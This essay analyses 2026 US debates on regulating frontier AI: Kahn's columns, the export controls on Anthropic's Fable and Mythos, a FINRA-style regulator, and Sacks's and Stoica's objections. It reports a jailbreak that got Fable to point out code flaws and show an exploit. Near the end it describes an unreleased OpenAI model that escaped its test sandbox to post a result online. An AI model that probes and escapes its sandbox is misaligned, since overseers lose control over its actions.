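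The argument is strongest for the kinds of safety that customers notice. A bank will pay for a model that doesn't leak secrets or ignore instructions, because those failures hurt the bank directly. It has much less reason to pay for protection against a pandemic, or for research like the Superalignment team's, which dealt with systems that don't exist yet.

Amodei accepts more of this than Kahn's article on the essay suggests. Anthropic runs filters that block help with biological weapons, and he writes that they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. He worries that other companies will remove their filters to save money, and he expects competition to make it harder to work on loss of control. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, February 2026) reported his admission that Anthropic itself struggles to balance safety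 with profits. The filters are better evidence of his sincerity than the essay's tone because they cost money, although the 5 percent figure is Anthropic's own.

Kahn thought price might be Anthropic's weak point. Most businesses would pay extra for a slightly more accurate model, but competing models were much cheaper, and he thought customers might stop paying the difference as the performance gap narrowed. Anthropic would then have to cut costs, and the filters would be an obvious place to start.

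## Kahn's case for regulating AI, and the objections to it

Kahn has wanted AI regulation for years but has doubted that governments would enforce it. In *When it comes to regulating A.I., rules are good. Enforcement is better* (Kahn, 2022), he took up an argument by Bryce Elder of the Financial Times about automated trading, where firms had used autonomous software for more than two decades. European law required them to test their algorithms and certify that they would work even when markets were under stress, but it specified no standard test, and firms mostly certified themselves. TraderServe, a consultancy, estimated that fewer than half had properly stress-tested their trading strategies. American authorities had won some large settlements, including $920 million from JPMorgan Chase in 2020 for manipulating metal markets, but European authorities had done nothing comparable. Kahn expected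 the same trouble in medicine under the EU's AI Act, which was then a draft.

On 30 June 2023 Kahn published a column on whether to think of AI as the atom bomb or the airliner. According to its headline on Fortune's *Tech regulation* page, the battle over such analogies would decide the fate of AI regulation. The two analogies lead to very different laws, because governments keep nuclear weapons for themselves and try to stop others from getting them, while private companies build and fly airliners under safety rules. In 2026 he mostly compared AI to ordinary regulated industries, though he also used the nuclear comparison.

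### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The US government's AI policy changed direction several times in the spring of 2026. On 19 May, in *The times they are a-changin'* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn described the government as suddenly warming to AI regulation. Two days later President Donald Trump put off signing an order that would have let companies submit their best models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor and former White House AI adviser, had led a last-minute push against the order with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI had supported the order. On 2 June Trump signed an order that let developers volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access before release, as Sen describes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*.

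Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's foreign employees. American "deemed export" rules treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, wherever that person is. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

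The order came after Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable, a way past its guardrails. The law firm Steptoe says the jailbreak got the model to point out security flaws in code and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit a flaw. Kahn wrote on 16 June in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) that many security experts thought the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Attackers could get the same help from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government had left alone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had personally called the White House about the problem, although Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Kahn dismissed the conspiracy theories about this but wanted Amazon to explain itself.

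Kahn concluded that the United States now had a mandatory licensing regime for frontier AI. Nobody outside the government knew the rules, and officials seemed to invent them as they went. He quoted Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who thought that secret rules would in practice be stricter for organisations the administration disliked. One of these was Anthropic, which the government had already labelled a "supply chain risk" for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. Kahn sympathised with Anthropic's request for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". He also warned that the government's reasoning could lead to nationalisation, because every frontier model has both civilian and military uses.

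Strictly speaking, a licence comes before release, and this order came after it. Officials had asked Anthropic to hold the models back, but it released them anyway. Kahn's description became more accurate within weeks. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to government-vetted partners, as Axios reported in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. The government lifted its controls on Mythos on 26 June and on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with it. Analysts at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also called the system a de facto licensing regime.

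On 2 July, in *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026), Kahn argued that the damage would last. Customers had learned that Washington could cut off an American model overnight, so depending on one for anything essential looked unwise. Europeans were the most worried, but American companies were also talking more about open models, and the best of those were Chinese. A company can run a Chinese model on its own cloud systems and keep its data out of China, but it still risks its reputation, and the US government might ban such models later.

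Some later evidence supports him. By August the British government was studying how much losing access to American models would harm the country, partly because of the Fable episode. But Anthropic's annualised revenue still rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to Bloomberg figures that Kahn relayed. Businesses may have been lining up alternatives while buying more of Claude, in which case the episode had not yet hurt Anthropic's sales.

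A move to open models would also make the security problem worse, because users can remove the small models, called classifiers, that companies use to screen requests for help with cyberattacks. Unpredictable controls on closed American models may therefore push people towards models that no government can control. Kahn saw momentum towards clearer rules in the United States and internationally, but wasn't sure they would come in time.

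### A FINRA for AI

In mid-July Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a more orderly approach, with a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the industry, that makes and enforces the industry's rules under government supervision.

Kahn explained the plan on 21 July in *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). The leading AI companies would fund the new body. Its board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community, and Axios reported that independents would hold a majority. The body would decide which models count as frontier and test them, working with government laboratories where national security was at stake. Companies would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass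 before a company could distribute it in the United States. Kahn wrote that the testers would get a model at least 30 days before release, but Axios reported up to 30 days, which would let a company give them only a week.

Kahn called the idea politically astute. Trump had repeatedly rejected licensing, but he might accept a voluntary body that cost taxpayers nothing. Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's proposal, and even Sacks said it had merit and was better than direct government regulation.

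Kahn's main worry was that FINRA is lenient with the firms that fund it. In the first year after it gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting estimated that at least 13 deserved the label, based on client complaints, regulatory trouble and ties to brokers from expelled firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. SLCG advises law firms that litigate over securities, so it is hardly neutral, but its finding is consistent with Bennett's account.

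Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer and scientific director of the safety nonprofit LawZero, objected to making the system voluntary at first. He understood the pragmatic case for this but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis had written only that formal rules "could quickly follow" once the tests worked, which left outsiders no timetable to check, as with OpenAI's pledge of computing power.

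Kahn also found that a rule about distribution in the United States would not cover a model that a government builds for its own armed forces, though such a model could be just as dangerous. The rule would cover foreign companies that want American customers, and other countries might follow American decisions, as many do with drug approvals.

Kahn wrote that FINRA might not be the best model for regulating AI, but that it might be "the closest thing we are going to get" from the Trump administration. He was judging Trump more than the plan. In June he had wanted a process set out in law, which Hassabis's plan would provide later, if at all.

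Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed such a body in April, published a tougher design on 30 July in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Congress would make membership compulsory for anyone with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold that only a handful of models on the market exceed. Independent governors would outnumber the industry's by two or three. A supervising agency, built from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could demand a rule by a deadline and write its own if the body failed to produce a good one. The agency could also punish companies directly. A levy on suppliers of computing power would fund the body, making it less dependent on any one AI developer. The body's tests would cover models that companies use only internally.

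Much of this already exists in finance. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules, but SLCG still found FINRA lenient. Thomas's design therefore depends on the supervisor using its powers. He acknowledges that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so an administration that dislikes regulation could appoint passive ones. To deal with open models, he proposes letting businesses deploy only those on a register of tested models and requiring them to attest that they have not weakened the safeguards. He does not address Kahn's point about military models.

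### Sacks's case against a "DMV for AI"

By August Sacks had turned against the idea. He compared a regulator for AI to the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He thought new models would have to wait for approval, and American companies would lose time while Chinese ones kept working. In July the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best American models. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) quotes his alternative, "permissionless innovation", which he thinks made America the leader in the internet. He told Fox Business, in *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that some frontier models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, but he wanted to address risks in a targeted way.

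Sacks also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which regulation is bent to serve the companies it is meant to restrain. In his view, Anthropic frightens people so that the government will pass rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate start-ups and open models. Kahn may once have suspected something similar of OpenAI, judging by a newsletter headline. When Sam Altman asked senators for licensing in May 2023, the headline on Kahn's newsletter called it "definitely good for OpenAI".

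The danger to open models is the strongest part of this argument. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a rule requiring companies to be able to withdraw every model would in effect ban open models. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported Sacks's prediction that voluntary standards would become law and that regulators would then apply the same standards to open and closed models. He was right about the first step, since Hassabis had openly proposed it.

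This reflects a worry about who controls AI. Sacks wrote that AI is "too powerful to centralize", and a regulator that can block models would decide which ones the public may use. Kahn's own account of the Fable controls supports Sacks's argument, because it describes the government using such power arbitrarily against a company it was already fighting. A law would make the rules clearer, but officials could still block models.

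### Kahn's replies

On 18 August Kahn sided with Dario Amodei, who had answered that the rules Anthropic supports often exempt smaller companies. Kahn repeated a quip by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Kahn granted that this had become less true after California passed a law on frontier AI. He wrote that regulation probably limits the number of restaurants somewhat and that large chains find it easier to comply. But he added that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and that the public is better off with food-safety laws.

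The restaurant example counters the broad claim that safety rules destroy competition, but it is much less relevant to frontier AI, which needs far more capital. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, about $19 billion of it on research and development, and Meta was expected to spend about $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Few companies can afford that with or without regulation, so the number of restaurants in San Francisco is not evidence that frontier AI would stay competitive.

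The difference in capital partly supports Kahn's case, though. A safety test adds little when a model already costs billions, and a rule limited to frontier models would spare start-ups that build smaller ones. But waiting for approval could cost more than the test itself. Hassabis wanted testers to approve each frontier model, whereas health inspectors don't approve each new dish before a restaurant serves it. More capital doesn't solve the problem of open models either, and Kahn did not say in August how his rules would treat them.

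Cars are a better comparison, since making them also takes a lot of capital. Kahn wrote that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. That is plausible, though he gave no evidence. But a DMV does not decide whether a carmaker may launch a new model, so the example supports safety rules in general more than it supports requiring approval before release.

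Kahn pointed out that China already has stricter laws than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content. But Sacks was worried about delay, and a labelling law need not hold up a release for a month. Kimi K3 isn't strong evidence for Sacks either, because Fable was unavailable for less than three weeks, which is too short to explain how Moonshot caught up. Kahn had also reported speculation that Moonshot trained its model on the outputs of American ones. Still, a narrow American lead makes any delay more harmful.

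Kahn also doubted that models built for national security should be exempt, and pointed out that the United States won the Cold War while regulating the manufacture and transport of nuclear material fairly strictly. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a country with safety rules must lose a strategic contest. It is less useful as a guide to what the rules should be, because nuclear material, unlike model weights, is scarce and hard to move. Strict nuclear rules also leave much power with the state, which is what Sacks fears.

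### Testing before release

Ion Stoica, another Berkeley computer scientist, accepts regulation but thinks most proposals focus too much on the period before a model's release. In a guest commentary for Fortune, *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), he argues that no test before release can anticipate every task, tool and setting a model will encounter, and that some of the tools may not exist yet. He would keep such tests as a baseline but focus mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what AI systems do in the real world. Obligations would grow with a system's autonomy and impact, and companies that disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would get legal protection. Stoica is executive chairman of several technology companies, including Databricks, so he has a stake in how governments regulate the industry.

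OpenAI provided some evidence for his view in July. Kahn reported that one of its unreleased models had received conflicting instructions about where to post a result, including one to use the website GitHub. The model was in a sandbox, a test environment without access to the wider internet. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then got out and posted the result. OpenAI said its existing evaluations had not captured such risks. It recommended monitoring an agent over a whole task, because a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to something malicious.

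But that model had not been released, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were also in a research environment. Rules that apply only after deployment would have missed both incidents, whereas Thomas would have examiners audit training and internal use. Stoica's comparison with criminal law is weakest for the worst harms, because punishment comes afterwards and could not undo an attack with a biological weapon that a model had helped someone make. Continuous monitoring works best when a company can still switch the model off. Kahn has not settled this question. In June he wrote that even a proper legal process would involve tough decisions about when to block a model.

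In December 2026, US policy still relied on voluntary commitments. Six companies that had signed a White House accord in September, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.
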